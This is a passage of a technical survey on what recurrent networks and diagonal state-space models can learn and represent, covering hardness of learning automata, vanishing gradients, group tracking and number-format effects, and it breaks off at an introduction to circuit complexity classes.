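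In RSA, anyone can encrypt a number $x$ by computing $y = x^e \bmod N$, where $e$ and $N$ are public. Decryption is $x = y^d \bmod N$, and only the owner of the key knows $d$. With the toy values $N = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, the message 5 becomes $125 \bmod 33 = 26$. The proof treats an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm:

1. The eavesdropper picks random messages $x$ and encrypts them herself. Each gives her an example of the decryption function, with $y$ as the input and the last bit of $x$ as the label.
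2. She adds to each input the numbers $y, y^2, y^4, \ldots$ modulo $N$, which anyone can compute. Decryption then only requires multiplying the right ones together. In the toy case $7 = 1 + 2 + 4$, so it is $26 \cdot 16 \cdot 25 \bmod 33 = 5$.
3. Because only this multiplication remains, a logical formula of polynomial size can compute the label.
4. A machine can evaluate such a formula with very little memory, and hence with only polynomially many configurations. If the input is written out enough times in a row, an automaton with one state per configuration can wait for each bit it needs to come round. Some small automaton therefore labels all the examples correctly.
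5. An efficient learner for small automata would find a good hypothesis from these examples. The eavesdropper could apply it to an intercepted message and predict the last bit, and even a slight advantage over guessing is enough to break RSA.

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, a 2025 survey, notes that the result for automata builds on previously known reductions.

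The learner may express its hypothesis in any form that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. The older theorem that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard applies only to learners that must return such an automaton. Kearns and Valiant give an example in which the hardness comes from this kind of restriction alone. Learning a disjunction of two conjunctions is NP-hard if the hypothesis must have the same form, but easy if it may have another. Their own theorem has no such restriction, so it covers gradient descent on a recurrent network of any polynomial size, and a perfect small network exists in every case where learning fails.

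The obstacle is computation. For automata with 100 states, 100,000 examples are enough to determine a good answer, but finding it by searching through $10^{430}$ candidates is infeasible. The theorem states that no efficient method can find a good answer for every automaton.

The theorem is a worst-case result. Its proof uses automata with a cryptographic key built into them, and a specification for a lift or a set of traffic lights presumably contains no such key. The theorem also concerns how learning time grows with the size of the automaton, so it does not rule out efficient learning of automata with at most ten states, of which there is a fixed number. Finally, it applies to learning from random examples. An efficient algorithm due to Dana Angluin can learn any automaton if it can choose its own queries.

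The PAC definition demands success on every distribution, but learning automata largely remains hard on simpler data. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) shows, under a different cryptographic assumption, that it is hard even when the inputs are uniformly random bits and the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. So when the automata met in practice are learnable, the reason has to be something about the automata themselves, which no theorem described here identifies.

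### Vanishing gradients

Gradient descent has a further difficulty with long sequences, even when the task is easy. To learn that an early symbol matters, it needs to know how the final state $h_T$ depends on an earlier state $h_t$. By the chain rule, this is a product with one matrix for each step in between:

$$\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_t} = J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1}, \qquad J_s = \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}.$$

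If each matrix scales vectors by 0.9, a hundred of them shrink the signal to less than 0.00003 of its original size. If each scales them by 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000 times. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. Vanishing gradients leave early inputs with almost no influence on the weight updates, while exploding gradients can make a single update far too large.

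Reliable memory makes the first problem worse. A single unit with the update $h' = \tanh(2h)$ can store one bit because it settles near 0.96 or −0.96. Near either value its derivative is about 0.17, so each step removes about 83% of any small error, which makes the memory robust, but also 83% of the gradient. After 20 steps, less than one part in $10^{15}$ of the gradient remains. The thresholds in the parity network remove both small errors and the gradient completely.

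The LSTM's design largely avoids this. Along the direct path between successive cell values, each step multiplies the gradient only by the forget gate's value, $f$. With $f = 0.993$, about half of the gradient remains after 100 steps. The drawback is that old errors also persist, as they did in counting.

### What gradient descent provably learns

Before 2019, proofs about recurrent networks covered either optimisation or generalisation. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *Can SGD Learn Recurrent Neural Networks with Provable Generalization?*, explain why the two were hard to combine. The available bounds on the number of examples needed depended on $\beta$, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the hidden state, and grew exponentially with sequence length if $\beta > 1$. Starting with weights small enough to give $\beta = 1$ makes the gradients vanish exponentially instead.

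Their theorem avoids this choice for an Elman network with ReLU units. The input and output weights keep their random starting values, and stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example at a time, trains only the recurrent matrix. The functions it learns have the form

$$F_j(x) = \sum_{i<j} \sum_{r=1}^{p} \phi_{i \to j,r}\big(\langle w_{i\to j,r},\, x_i\rangle\big),$$

where $F_j$ is the output at step $j$ and each $\phi$ is smooth. Each term depends on one earlier input $x_i$, and the terms are simply added up. If the best function of this form has average loss OPT, training reaches OPT $+\, \epsilon$ on new data from the same distribution. When the $\phi$ are polynomials of fixed degree, the necessary width and number of examples are polynomial in the length $L$ and in $1/\epsilon$. For functions such as $\sin$ and $\tanh$ the bound is $L^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$, slightly more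 than polynomial.

A sum of this kind cannot compute parity, even of two symbols. Its values on 00 and 11 add up to the same total as its values on 01 and 10, which leads to the same contradiction as for a single threshold unit. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that how their functions treat an input can depend on its position but not on the values of the inputs before it. Their proof treats the information the hidden state carries about earlier inputs as noise.

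Panigrahi and Goyal (2021), in *Learning and Generalization in RNNs*, removed this restriction. Their functions take the whole sequence at once,

$$F(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{p} b_r\, \phi_r\big(\langle w_r,\, [x_1, \ldots, x_L]\rangle\big),$$

which is a feedforward network with one hidden layer. With enough terms, such networks can approximate any continuous function of the sequence. Gradient descent trains the input weights as well as the recurrent ones.

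The proof has four steps. First, when the network is very wide, training barely moves each weight, and the output is close to a linear function of those changes. Second, some small change to the random starting weights makes this linear approximation compute the target. Third, the loss is convex in the linear approximation, so gradient descent finds weights that do about as well as those in the second step. Fourth, a standard argument bounds the gap between the loss on training data and the loss on new data. The new idea is in the second step, where Panigrahi and Goyal show that a fixed matrix can approximately recover the entire input sequence from the hidden state of a wide random network.

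Their first example is the language of strings with exactly one 1. If $s$ is the number of 1s, then $2s - s^2$ is 1 when $s = 1$ and 0 or less otherwise, so a single quadratic unit is enough to recognize the language. Allen-Zhu and Li's class does not contain this function.

Panigrahi and Goyal also say that parity has low complexity in their class. One unit can certainly represent it, because $\cos(\pi s)$ is 1 for even $s$ and −1 for odd $s$. But this is hard to square with their main theorem. The width it requires is polynomial in a complexity measure

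$$C \ge \sum_i |c_i|\,(10^4 R)^i,$$

where the $c_i$ are the coefficients of the Taylor series of $\phi$ and $R$ grows with the length of the sequence. A quadratic gives a polynomial in $R$, though with a constant of $10^8$. For the cosine the sum is exponential in $R$, so the guarantee appears to require a network exponentially wide in the length of the string.

Some regular languages must have high complexity in this sense. If every small automaton had polynomial complexity, the theorem would provide an efficient learner for all of them, which would contradict Kearns and Valiant's result. Panigrahi and Goyal say that for some regular languages the complexity may grow faster than any polynomial in the length.

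They also admit that the theorem applies only to networks far wider than those used in practice, that it doesn't cover LSTMs, and that it doesn't extend to sequences longer than those in training. As far as they know, all work on generalisation in recurrent networks shares the last limitation. Their theorem has it because the network in the proof remembers the whole input and computes the answer from that memory, so a longer input needs a wider network. The two-unit parity network needs to store only one bit, however long the input is.

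### Learning from traces of a computation

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, obtain a guarantee for every length by changing the training data. Their networks move around an unbounded grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The networks are trained on traces of an expert carrying out the task, rather than on questions paired with answers. Each trace lists the symbols the expert read and wrote and the moves it made, but not its internal state.

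The main model is a linear recurrent network, $h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$, with a separate matrix for each input symbol. After training on 25 traces of binary addition with at most three digits per number, it added numbers of 5,000 digits, the longest tested. Ordinary RNNs and GRUs also generalised to very long inputs in binary arithmetic.

Papazov and colleagues then converted trained linear models into finite-state controllers and proved that the controllers are equivalent to the expert on inputs of any length. For the neural networks themselves, exactness depends on stability assumptions that the researchers checked only by experiment. The results for RNNs and GRUs are experimental.

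These proofs establish the outcome of particular training runs, but not that training will succeed on a new task. Papazov and colleagues cite a theorem that rules out a general guarantee. When the permitted inputs are restricted, no algorithm can learn every expert of this kind from polynomially many traces of polynomial length.

### Measuring how much data a task needs

The amounts of data that the theorems prove sufficient are much too large to predict what a real network will learn from a given training set. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious experiment, varying how often a task appears in the data and measuring performance, can mislead.

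The first example is a probabilistic automaton with two branches. Strings that start with *a* contain only *a*'s, and strings that start with *b* contain an odd number of *b*'s (the parity branch). Changing the automaton's probabilities so that it generates more parity strings also changes how long the strings are. If a network then does better on parity, the change in length may be the reason, rather than the extra examples.

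To separate the two, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues leave the automaton's probabilities unchanged but fix how many times the target event occurs in the sample. To calculate how to sample, they replace each transition's probability with a list giving the probability of each number of occurrences. Combining these lists along all paths gives the distribution of the count for a whole string. Suppose a string contains the event 0, 1 or 2 times with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data must consist of two strings with exactly two occurrences between them. The possible splits 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 2 + 0 have probabilities 0.10, 0.09 and 0.10, so the sampler chooses them in those proportions. It then generates each string step by step, keeping track of how many occurrences remain.

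For the parity automaton, researchers drew 500 strings for each setting, trained ten LSTMs and ten transformers on them, and kept the best of each. They scored the networks separately for each state by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the automaton's. In the state for an odd number of b's, as parity examples became more common, the LSTM's divergence fell to about a tenth of the transformer's, which stopped improving.

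The correlational estimate, which compares unmodified samples from many automata, was most clearly wrong in a second experiment with random automata of 50 states. By that estimate, the networks seemed to get worse at predicting a symbol as it became more common, up to about 250 occurrences, and only then improved. When the researchers fixed the count directly, more occurrences helped from the start. The estimate was wrong because the automata that naturally produced few occurrences happened to be easier to learn.

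Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each architecture at only one size and don't present the results as a thorough comparison of LSTMs and transformers. They also trained the networks on the automaton's exact probabilities for the next symbol, which carry more information than the single symbol used in ordinary training, so the counts at which performance improved don't transfer directly to ordinary data. Their score, like the PAC definition, weights strings by how often the automaton generates them, so a network could score very well on parity and still fail on strings much longer than the automaton usually generates.

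## Diagonal linear networks: an exact limit and what training reaches

An LSTM or GRU has to compute its states one at a time because its gates depend on the previous state, so training on long sequences is slow. Linear recurrent networks avoid this delay by using a simpler update. That simplicity let Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues work out exactly how many layers certain tasks require, and they then checked whether training finds the solutions (*The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, 2026).

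### The linear update

A linear recurrent network computes

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t).$$

The matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ may depend on the current symbol in any way, but not on the layer's own state. Two steps in a row then amount to one step of the same form. For a single coordinate,

$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2).$$

A computer can therefore use a parallel scan, which merges neighbouring steps in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on. With enough processors, a thousand steps take about ten rounds.

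Merging two full $d \times d$ matrices takes about $d^3$ multiplications. In a diagonal network, $A$ is zero off its diagonal, so each coordinate updates separately as $h' = a(x)h + b(x)$, and merging two matrices takes only $d$ multiplications. Many state-space models (SSMs), a family of linear recurrent networks that grew out of control theory, are diagonal for this reason.

The best-known example is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao designed for language. Its coefficients are $a(x) = e^{-\lambda\Delta(x)}$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ is learned and $\Delta(x) \ge 0$ is computed from the input, so they always lie between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the update becomes

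$$h' = a(x)\,h + (1 - a(x))\,u(x),$$

where $u(x)$ is a linear function of the input. This is a weighted average of old and new, like the GRU's, except that the weight ignores the state. When $\Delta$ is 0 the coordinate keeps its value, and when $\Delta$ is large it takes the new one. The readout is nonlinear, and in a stack of layers the coefficients may also depend on the states of the layers below, so the stack as a whole is not linear.

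### Parity with non-negative coefficients

*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* proved that networks like Mamba, with coefficients that are never negative, cannot recognise parity at finite precision. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) give another proof in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* that takes account of floating-point rounding. For parity, the argument goes as follows:

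1. On a long run of 1s, each coordinate of the first layer applies the same function at every step, $f(h) = \text{round}(\text{round}(ah) + b)$.
2. If $a \ge 0$, this function never reverses the order of two numbers. Multiplying by $a$, adding $b$ and rounding all preserve order, so $h \le h'$ gives $f(h) \le f(h')$.
3. If the first step does not lower the coordinate, then $h_1 \ge h_0$, so $h_2 = f(h_1) \ge f(h_0) = h_1$, and the coordinate never comes down. If the first step lowers it, it never goes back up.
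4. The format has finitely many values, counting infinity as one of them, so the coordinate eventually stops changing.
5. Once the whole first layer has stopped, the second layer receives the same input at every step, and the same argument applies to it and then to each layer above.

After that point, another 1 does not change the state. The readout receives the same state for an odd and an even number of 1s, so it is wrong about one of them.

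How soon this happens depends on the coefficients. With $a = 0.9$, the distance from the final value shrinks by a tenth at each step, and a 32-bit coordinate typically settles after about 160 steps. With $a = b = 1$, the coordinate counts the 1s correctly up to 16,777,216, so a readout that could tell odd from even would be right until then. The proof doesn't rule out success at ordinary lengths. But on a run of 1s, the states don't repeat before they settle, so the network uses a different state for each number of 1s until then, while the parity automaton uses only two states.

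### Negative and complex coefficients

A diagonal linear network can compute parity if a coefficient can be −1. A coordinate starts at 1 and is multiplied by −1 for every 1 in the input and by 1 for every 0, with $b = 0$. On 1101 its values are −1, 1, 1, −1, and a negative value means the number of 1s so far is odd. Changing a sign involves no rounding, so this works at any length. Step 2 of the proof above doesn't hold here, because multiplying by −1 reverses order. The coefficient must also depend on the input, since a constant −1 would change the sign on the 0s too.

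Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a stack of linear layers can compute parity at every length in finite precision only if some layer has a negative eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line, and the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix are its diagonal coefficients. They modified Mamba by replacing each coefficient $a$ with $2a - 1$, which extends the range down to −1. In 32-bit arithmetic, $2a - 1$ rounds to exactly −1 whenever $a$ is below about one in a hundred million.

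They made a similar change to DeltaNet, a linear network that is not diagonal. Its matrix is

$$A = I - \beta\,kk^\top,$$

where the input determines the number $\beta$ and the unit vector $k$. This multiplies the part of the state along $k$ by $1 - \beta$ and leaves everything at right angles to $k$ alone. With $\beta$ between 0 and 1, no eigenvalue is negative, so DeltaNet cannot compute parity. If $\beta$ can be as large as 2, the factor reaches −1 and the matrix becomes a reflection. Grazzi and colleagues found improvements on parity and on real-world tasks. A reflection can do something no diagonal matrix can. With $\beta = 2$ and $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, it swaps two coordinates of the state.

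Even with negative coefficients, a diagonal network cannot count modulo 3. If $f$ reverses order, applying it twice preserves order, so on a long run of 1s a coordinate ends up constant or alternating between two values. A second layer can then have a period of 4 and a third a period of 8, but no layer can have a period of 3. Complex coefficients solve this because multiplying by $e^{2\pi i/3}$ rotates the state by a third of a turn, which returns it to its start after three 1s. The network stores each complex number as two real numbers.

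### When order matters

Many tasks, unlike parity and counting, depend on the order of the symbols. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of a short program that sets the variables x, y and z to 0, 1 and 2, then swaps the values of x and y, then y and z, then x and y again. The values go from (0, 1, 2) to (1, 0, 2), then (1, 2, 0), then (2, 1, 0), so x ends as 2. Swapping y and z first and then x and y would give (2, 0, 1) after two swaps instead of (1, 2, 0).

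The six ways of rearranging three objects form the group $S_3$. A group is a set with an associative way of combining any two elements, meaning that $(ab)c = a(bc)$. It has an identity element, which changes nothing, and every element has an inverse. If the order of the elements doesn't matter, so that $ab = ba$, the group is Abelian. Addition modulo $n$ gives the Abelian group $C_n$, and parity is $C_2$. To track a group, a network reads a sequence of its elements and, after each one, outputs the combined effect of those read so far. Groups matter for automata in general because Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every finite automaton can be built from a cascade of groups and simple resettable memories.

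Shakerinava and colleagues first prove that a single complex diagonal layer can track a group at finite precision exactly when the group is Abelian. If $b$ were always 0 this would be obvious, since multiplications can be done in any order. The difficulty is that adding $b$ makes order matter. Suppose a real coordinate starts at 1/4, swapping x and y applies $h \mapsto -h$, and swapping y and z applies $h \mapsto 1 - h$. Two different sequences that both exchange x and z then give:

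| Swaps | Successive states |
|---|---|
| xy, yz, xy | −1/4, 5/4, −5/4 |
| yz, xy, yz | 3/4, −3/4, 7/4 |

Every state has the form $n \pm 1/4$, and the sign together with $n$ modulo 3 identifies the permutation. For example, $-5/4 = -1 - 1/4$ and $7/4 = 2 - 1/4$ represent the same permutation because −1 and 2 are equal modulo 3. One layer would therefore be enough for $S_3$ in exact arithmetic. But if the two swaps keep alternating, the state moves by 1 every two symbols and eventually exceeds what the number format can hold.

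The proof shows that something like this always happens. If an input makes a coordinate shrink towards a point, grow or drift, repeating that input enough times erases whatever the coordinate held. The number of repetitions can be chosen so that together they leave the objects unchanged, so the network still needs the information it has lost. Only rotations about a fixed centre avoid this. Rotations about two different centres can combine into a drift, so all the useful rotations of a coordinate must share a centre, and then their order makes no difference.

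In 32-bit arithmetic, the states of the one-coordinate layer above remain exact up to about 4.2 million, so it would track the two swaps correctly for more than eight million symbols before failing. But it would need a readout that can reduce numbers in the millions modulo 3, which seems very hard to learn.

### How many layers a group needs

The main theorem says that $k$ complex diagonal layers can track a group $G$ at finite precision exactly when there is a series

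$$G = G_k \trianglerighteq G_{k-1} \trianglerighteq \cdots \trianglerighteq G_0 = \{e\}$$

in which every factor $G_{i+1}/G_i$ is Abelian. Here $e$ is the identity, and the symbol $\trianglerighteq$ means that each group contains the next as a normal subgroup. A subgroup $N$ of $G$ is normal if we can sort $G$ into classes, whose members differ only by elements of $N$, and combine the classes consistently with each other. The classes then form a smaller group, the factor $G/N$.

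In $S_3$, the identity and the two rotations (which move all three objects round in a circle) form a normal subgroup, $C_3$. The three swaps form the other class. Two swaps make a rotation or the identity, and a swap combined with a rotation makes a swap. The two classes therefore combine like Even and Odd, so the factor is $C_2$. Two layers are enough because $C_3$ and $C_2$ are both Abelian, but one layer is not, because $S_3$ is not Abelian.

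The theorem shows that permutations of four objects need three layers. For permutations of five objects no such series exists, so no number of diagonal layers is enough. An earlier argument for the five-object limit used circuit complexity and relied on an unproved conjecture, which the new proof does not need. Both the possibility result and the limit allow the coefficients and the readout to be any functions of their inputs, so the theorem does not establish how large the parts of a real network that compute them would have to be.

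### Two layers for three objects

Let $s$ be the swap of x and y, and let $r$ be the rotation that turns (0, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 0). Every permutation is $s^\alpha r^\beta$, meaning $\alpha$ swaps followed by $\beta$ rotations, where $\alpha$ is 0 or 1 and $\beta$ is 0, 1 or 2. For example, swapping y and z is $sr$.

The first layer multiplies its state $h^{(1)}$ by $(-1)^\alpha$, so it tracks whether the permutation so far is even or odd. The second layer stores a number $c$ from 0 to 2 as a point on a circle, and adds $\beta$ to it modulo 3 if the new $h^{(1)}$ is 1 or subtracts $\beta$ if it is −1. The direction has to change because a rotation followed by a swap is the same as the swap followed by the opposite rotation. On the three swaps in the program, the layers take these values:

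| Swap | $\alpha, \beta$ | $h^{(1)}$ | $c$ | Permutation so far | x, y, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1 | 0 | identity | 0, 1, 2 |
| x and y | 1, 0 | −1 | 0 | $s$ | 1, 0, 2 |
| y and z | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | $r$ | 1, 2, 0 |
| x and y | 1, 0 | −1 | 1 | $sr^2$ | 2, 1, 0 |

The readout gets the permutation by taking the number of swaps from $h^{(1)}$ and the number of rotations from $h^{(1)}c$ modulo 3. In the last row, $h^{(1)}c$ is −1, which is 2 modulo 3, so the permutation is $sr^2$. Each layer only multiplies its own state by a number, so both layers are diagonal.

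### What the trained networks learned

Shakerinava and colleagues trained one-layer and two-layer networks on nine groups. Tracking a product such as $C_2 \times C_4$ means running two counters side by side. $A_4$ consists of the 12 even permutations of four objects, and $A_5$ of the 60 even permutations of five. Training sequences grew from length 2 to length 60, and test sequences were up to 1,000 long. A network's score is the greatest length, from 100 upwards, at which it was more than 90% accurate. The researchers searched over state sizes and learning rates and reported the best of three random seeds.

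The table compares standard Mamba, Mamba with negative coefficients, an ordinary RNN and two versions of the AUSSM, a diagonal network whose complex coefficients all have size 1. The simple version of the AUSSM leaves out $b$ and a scaling term, which are unnecessary for groups according to the theory. Each cell gives the score with one layer, then with two, and a dash means the network did not reach 100.

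| Group | Complex diagonal layers needed | Mamba | Negative Mamba | Simple AUSSM | AUSSM | RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_2$ | 1 | – / – | 1000 / 1000 | 160 / 1000 | 1000 / 200 | 1000 / 1000 |
| $C_6$ | 1 | – / – | – / – | 240 / 240 | 940 / 100 | 1000 / 1000 |
| $C_{24}$ | 1 | – / – | – / – | 240 / 300 | 260 / 160 | 1000 / 1000 |
| $C_{60}$ | 1 | – / – | – / – | 300 / 260 | 240 / – | – / – |
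| $C_2 \times C_4$ | 1 | – / – | – / 360 | 140 / 160 | 200 / – | 1000 / 1000 |
| $C_3 \times C_6$ | 1 | – / – | – / – | 500 / 260 | 200 / 200 | – / – |
| $S_3$ | 2 | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | 1000 / 1000 |
| $A_4$ | 2 | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | 1000 / 1000 |
| $A_5$ | None suffice | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – | – / – |

(Their text says that the two-layer RNN struggled on $A_4$, but their table shows it succeeding there and failing on $C_3 \times C_6$.)

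No network did better than the theory allows. Mamba learned none of the groups, and negative Mamba with one layer learned only parity. With two layers, negative Mamba also learned $C_2 \times C_4$, which fits the theorem because $C_4$ breaks down into two copies of $C_2$.

The two-layer AUSSMs are the clearest case of networks that could represent a task but did not learn it. Both versions can represent $S_3$ and $A_4$ exactly, but neither reached length 100 on either group. The RNN learned both groups up to length 1,000 with a single layer, so the training data were good enough. The score doesn't show whether the AUSSMs learned the groups at the training lengths.

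Even on the Abelian groups, the AUSSMs mostly failed long before length 1,000, although a correct network would work at every length. Small errors in the angle of rotation could explain some of this. The 60 points that represent $C_{60}$ are 6 degrees apart, so an error of 0.01 degrees per symbol, always in the same direction, would move the state halfway to the next point after 300 symbols. Such errors cannot be the whole explanation, because the one-layer simple AUSSM reached only length 160 on parity, whose two points are 180 degrees apart.

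When Shakerinava and colleagues started an AUSSM close to the hand-built weights for $S_3$, it learned the task and worked on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. The problem for $S_3$ therefore seems to be getting near the solution. In the counting experiments of Abudy and colleagues, ordinary training moved networks away from correct weights.

The failures on $A_5$ are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look, because the RNN also failed and no such limit applies to it. *Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026) provides a better comparison. LSTMs and GRUs solved all five of its tasks, including $A_5$ and the full group of permutations of five objects, $S_5$. The best existing network that can be trained in parallel, which applies several DeltaNet-style matrices per symbol, solved four. Santoni's own design, whose matrices combine rotations with a separate scaling of each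 coordinate, solved all five. Without the rotations, its accuracy on $S_5$ and $A_5$ fell to chance, as expected if the limit on diagonal networks were the cause.

### What helps a network learn to track state

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much data networks need to learn addition modulo $m$. They searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, and used more than 200,000 runs in all. The recurrent networks were an LSTM and a linear network with a full matrix, $h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1}$. For parity on strings of up to 30 symbols, they needed this many training strings:

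| Answers given in training | LSTM | Full-matrix linear network |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final answer | 54 | 70 |
| The running answer after each symbol | 2 | 1 |
| All the running answers, after the whole string | 37,100 | Not learned |

A single string of 30 symbols with an answer after each one contains every transition of the parity automaton many times. The third format contains the same information, but the network has to remember the whole string before it can answer. These figures are for the luckiest of 15 runs, so they show how little data can be enough, and a typical run may need more.

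Training with an answer after each symbol helps more on harder tasks. With only final answers, the LSTM failed to learn addition for any modulus of 20 or more, even on strings of at most five symbols. With the intermediate answers, it learned addition modulo 100 on strings of up to 30 symbols from about 28,500 examples.

When only the final answer was available, short strings were more useful than long ones. The LSTM needed 54 strings of mixed lengths to learn parity, but only 16 when they were taken shortest first. Those 16 strings had at most four symbols each, so the LSTM apparently learned the rule from very short strings and could apply it to much longer ones.

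Ebrahimi and colleagues also compared the data needed to learn all lengths together with the total needed to learn each length separately. In the first two formats, the LSTM and the full-matrix network needed much less data to learn the lengths together, which suggests that they used the same mechanism at every length. The reduction was far smaller for Mamba. The networks with large reductions were also the ones that worked on strings longer than any in training.

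These results make it less likely that the training data caused the diagonal networks to fail on $S_3$. Shakerinava and colleagues gave the correct answer after every element and began with short sequences, which are the two conditions that helped most. The full-matrix network also shows that a linear update can be easy to train, although the figures above are for an Abelian task.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, by Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026), looks at the form of the input. Its networks are transformers that apply the same block to the whole sequence repeatedly, once for each operation in the sequence, so they are recurrent in a different sense from the one used so far. The task was to follow swaps among five coloured balls, with 2 to 10 swaps in training. The table shows the percentage of sequences for which the network got all five balls right, averaged over three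 seeds.

| Each swap written as | Positions numbered | 2–10 swaps | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | No | 100 | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| One token | Yes | 100 | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| A sentence of several tokens | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A sentence of several tokens | Yes | 100 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Three of the four networks were perfect at the training lengths, but only one of those did well on slightly longer sequences. Numbering the positions probably hurts because the network can tie what it learns to particular positions, and longer sequences contain positions it has never seen. An ordinary recurrent network has no position numbers, but it could still struggle with swaps written as sentences because it would have to work out where each swap begins and ends. A larger version of the best network reached 35.1% on 20 to 40 swaps, and even the strongest networks were close to guessing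 on 40 to 80.

### The same network in different arithmetic

The proof that non-negative coefficients cannot track parity relies on addition preserving order. Floating-point addition does, but unsigned integers on most hardware wrap round, so that with 4 bits $15 + 1 = 0$. Nowak and colleagues use this to build a diagonal layer that computes parity with a coefficient of 1:

$$h' = h + 8x \pmod{16}.$$

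The state starts at 15. The first 1 adds 8, giving 23, which wraps round to 7. The second 1 adds 8 again and returns the state to 15. Adding 8 reverses the order of 7 and 15, so step 2 of the proof fails. The limit on parity in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* therefore depends on an assumption about arithmetic that the theorem does not state.

The abstract of Nowak and colleagues' paper says that unsigned integers allow a diagonal network to count modulo any even number. Their proofs establish this only for powers of 2, and they rule out every other modulus, including 6. An update $h \mapsto ah + b$ modulo $2^p$ can be undone only if $a$ is odd, which leaves $2^{p-1} \cdot 2^p$ such updates. They form a group whose size is a power of 2, so none of them can return to its starting point after exactly three steps. For real coefficients, the possible moduli are:

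| Arithmetic | Coefficients | One layer | More layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating point | Non-negative | None | None |
| Floating point | Any sign | 2 | All powers of 2 |
| Unsigned $p$-bit integers that wrap round | Non-negative | Powers of 2 up to $2^p$ | All powers of 2 |

Stacking layers lets a floating-point network with negative coefficients do what an integer network does in one layer. To count 1s modulo 4, for example, the first layer tracks whether the count is odd, and the second changes sign whenever a 1 arrives and the count was already odd.

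Converting a trained Mamba to integers would not necessarily allow it to compute parity. Machine-learning software often clamps integers, replacing any result outside the allowed range with the nearest value inside it. Clamping preserves order, so the original proof still applies when the coefficients are non-negative. The network would also need the right weights, and Nowak and colleagues do not claim that training would find them.

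However, clamping can make a full-matrix linear network more powerful. Suppose the software clamps every result to the range from −127 to 127, and the network subtracts 127 from a number and then adds it back. Subtracting 127 from −5 gives −132, which is clamped to −127, so adding 127 gives 0. Starting from 5, the subtraction gives −122 and the addition returns 5. Together, these steps compute exactly the ReLU function, so a network whose update is written as linear can behave like a ReLU network and simulate any finite automaton.

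Changing the number format can also change what a given set of weights computes. In 32-bit arithmetic, a coefficient of −0.999 gives a slightly faulty parity counter, whose state shrinks to less than 1% of its original size after 5,000 1s. In bfloat16 the coefficient rounds to −1, which makes the counter exact. Rounding can also introduce errors. A third of a turn involves $\sqrt{3}/2$, which no floating-point format stores exactly, so the second layer of the $S_3$ network may turn through slightly the wrong angle at every step. Shakerinava and colleagues assume enough precision to tell the points apart and do not track these rounding errors over time. Santoni avoids the problem for permutations of five objects with a full-matrix construction whose states are whole numbers from −4 to 4, which 8-bit integers can store exactly however long the sequence is.

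The order of operations matters as well. In 32-bit floating point, $(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ is 0, but $1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24})$ is 1. The parallel scan regroups steps, so it can give different results from running the same network one symbol at a time. Nowak and colleagues' theorems assume that the software finishes each step before starting the next and always evaluates a step in the same order. A program that generates text symbol by symbol can meet these conditions, but a parallel scan does not, so the proof about parity does not cover it, even though both programs use the same weights and implement the same equation. Some hardware also changes the order of operations from one run to the next, in which case the weights and the input do not fully determine the output. Applying one of these theorems to a deployed network therefore requires checking the number format, the treatment of overflow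 and the order of evaluation in the program that actually runs.

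## Circuit complexity bounds on linear and nonlinear networks

Linear recurrent networks train quickly because a computer can merge their steps in pairs instead of taking them one at a time. Circuit complexity, the study of how large and deep a logic circuit must be to solve a problem, can help determine what these networks give up for that speed. If a shallow circuit can compute everything a network computes, then the network cannot solve any problem that requires a deep circuit.

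### Circuits and parallel time

A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates connected without loops. Its inputs are bits, each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT, and one gate outputs the answer. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer. If every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready, the depth is the time the circuit takes, however many gates it has.

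A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem about strings of every length needs one circuit for each length $n$. Circuit complexity classes limit how fast size and depth may grow with $n$. In the classes below, size is at most polynomial in $n$, and a simple algorithm must be able to produce the circuit for each $n$, which rules out circuits with uncomputable information built in.

Parity shows how much the type of gate matters. A circuit of two-input gates can compute the parity of 1,024 bits in ten rounds of XOR, and the depth grows like $\log n$. A circuit of majority gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if more than half of them are 1, needs only a fixed number of layers. For each $k$, one such gate (with some constant inputs added) tests whether at least $k$ bits are 1. The next layers use these tests to check whether the number of 1s is exactly 1, exactly 3,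 or any other odd number.

The classes that matter here, from smallest to largest, are:

- TC0: circuits of constant depth, with majority gates and gates that take any number of inputs;
- NC1: circuits of depth proportional to $\log n$, with two-input gates;
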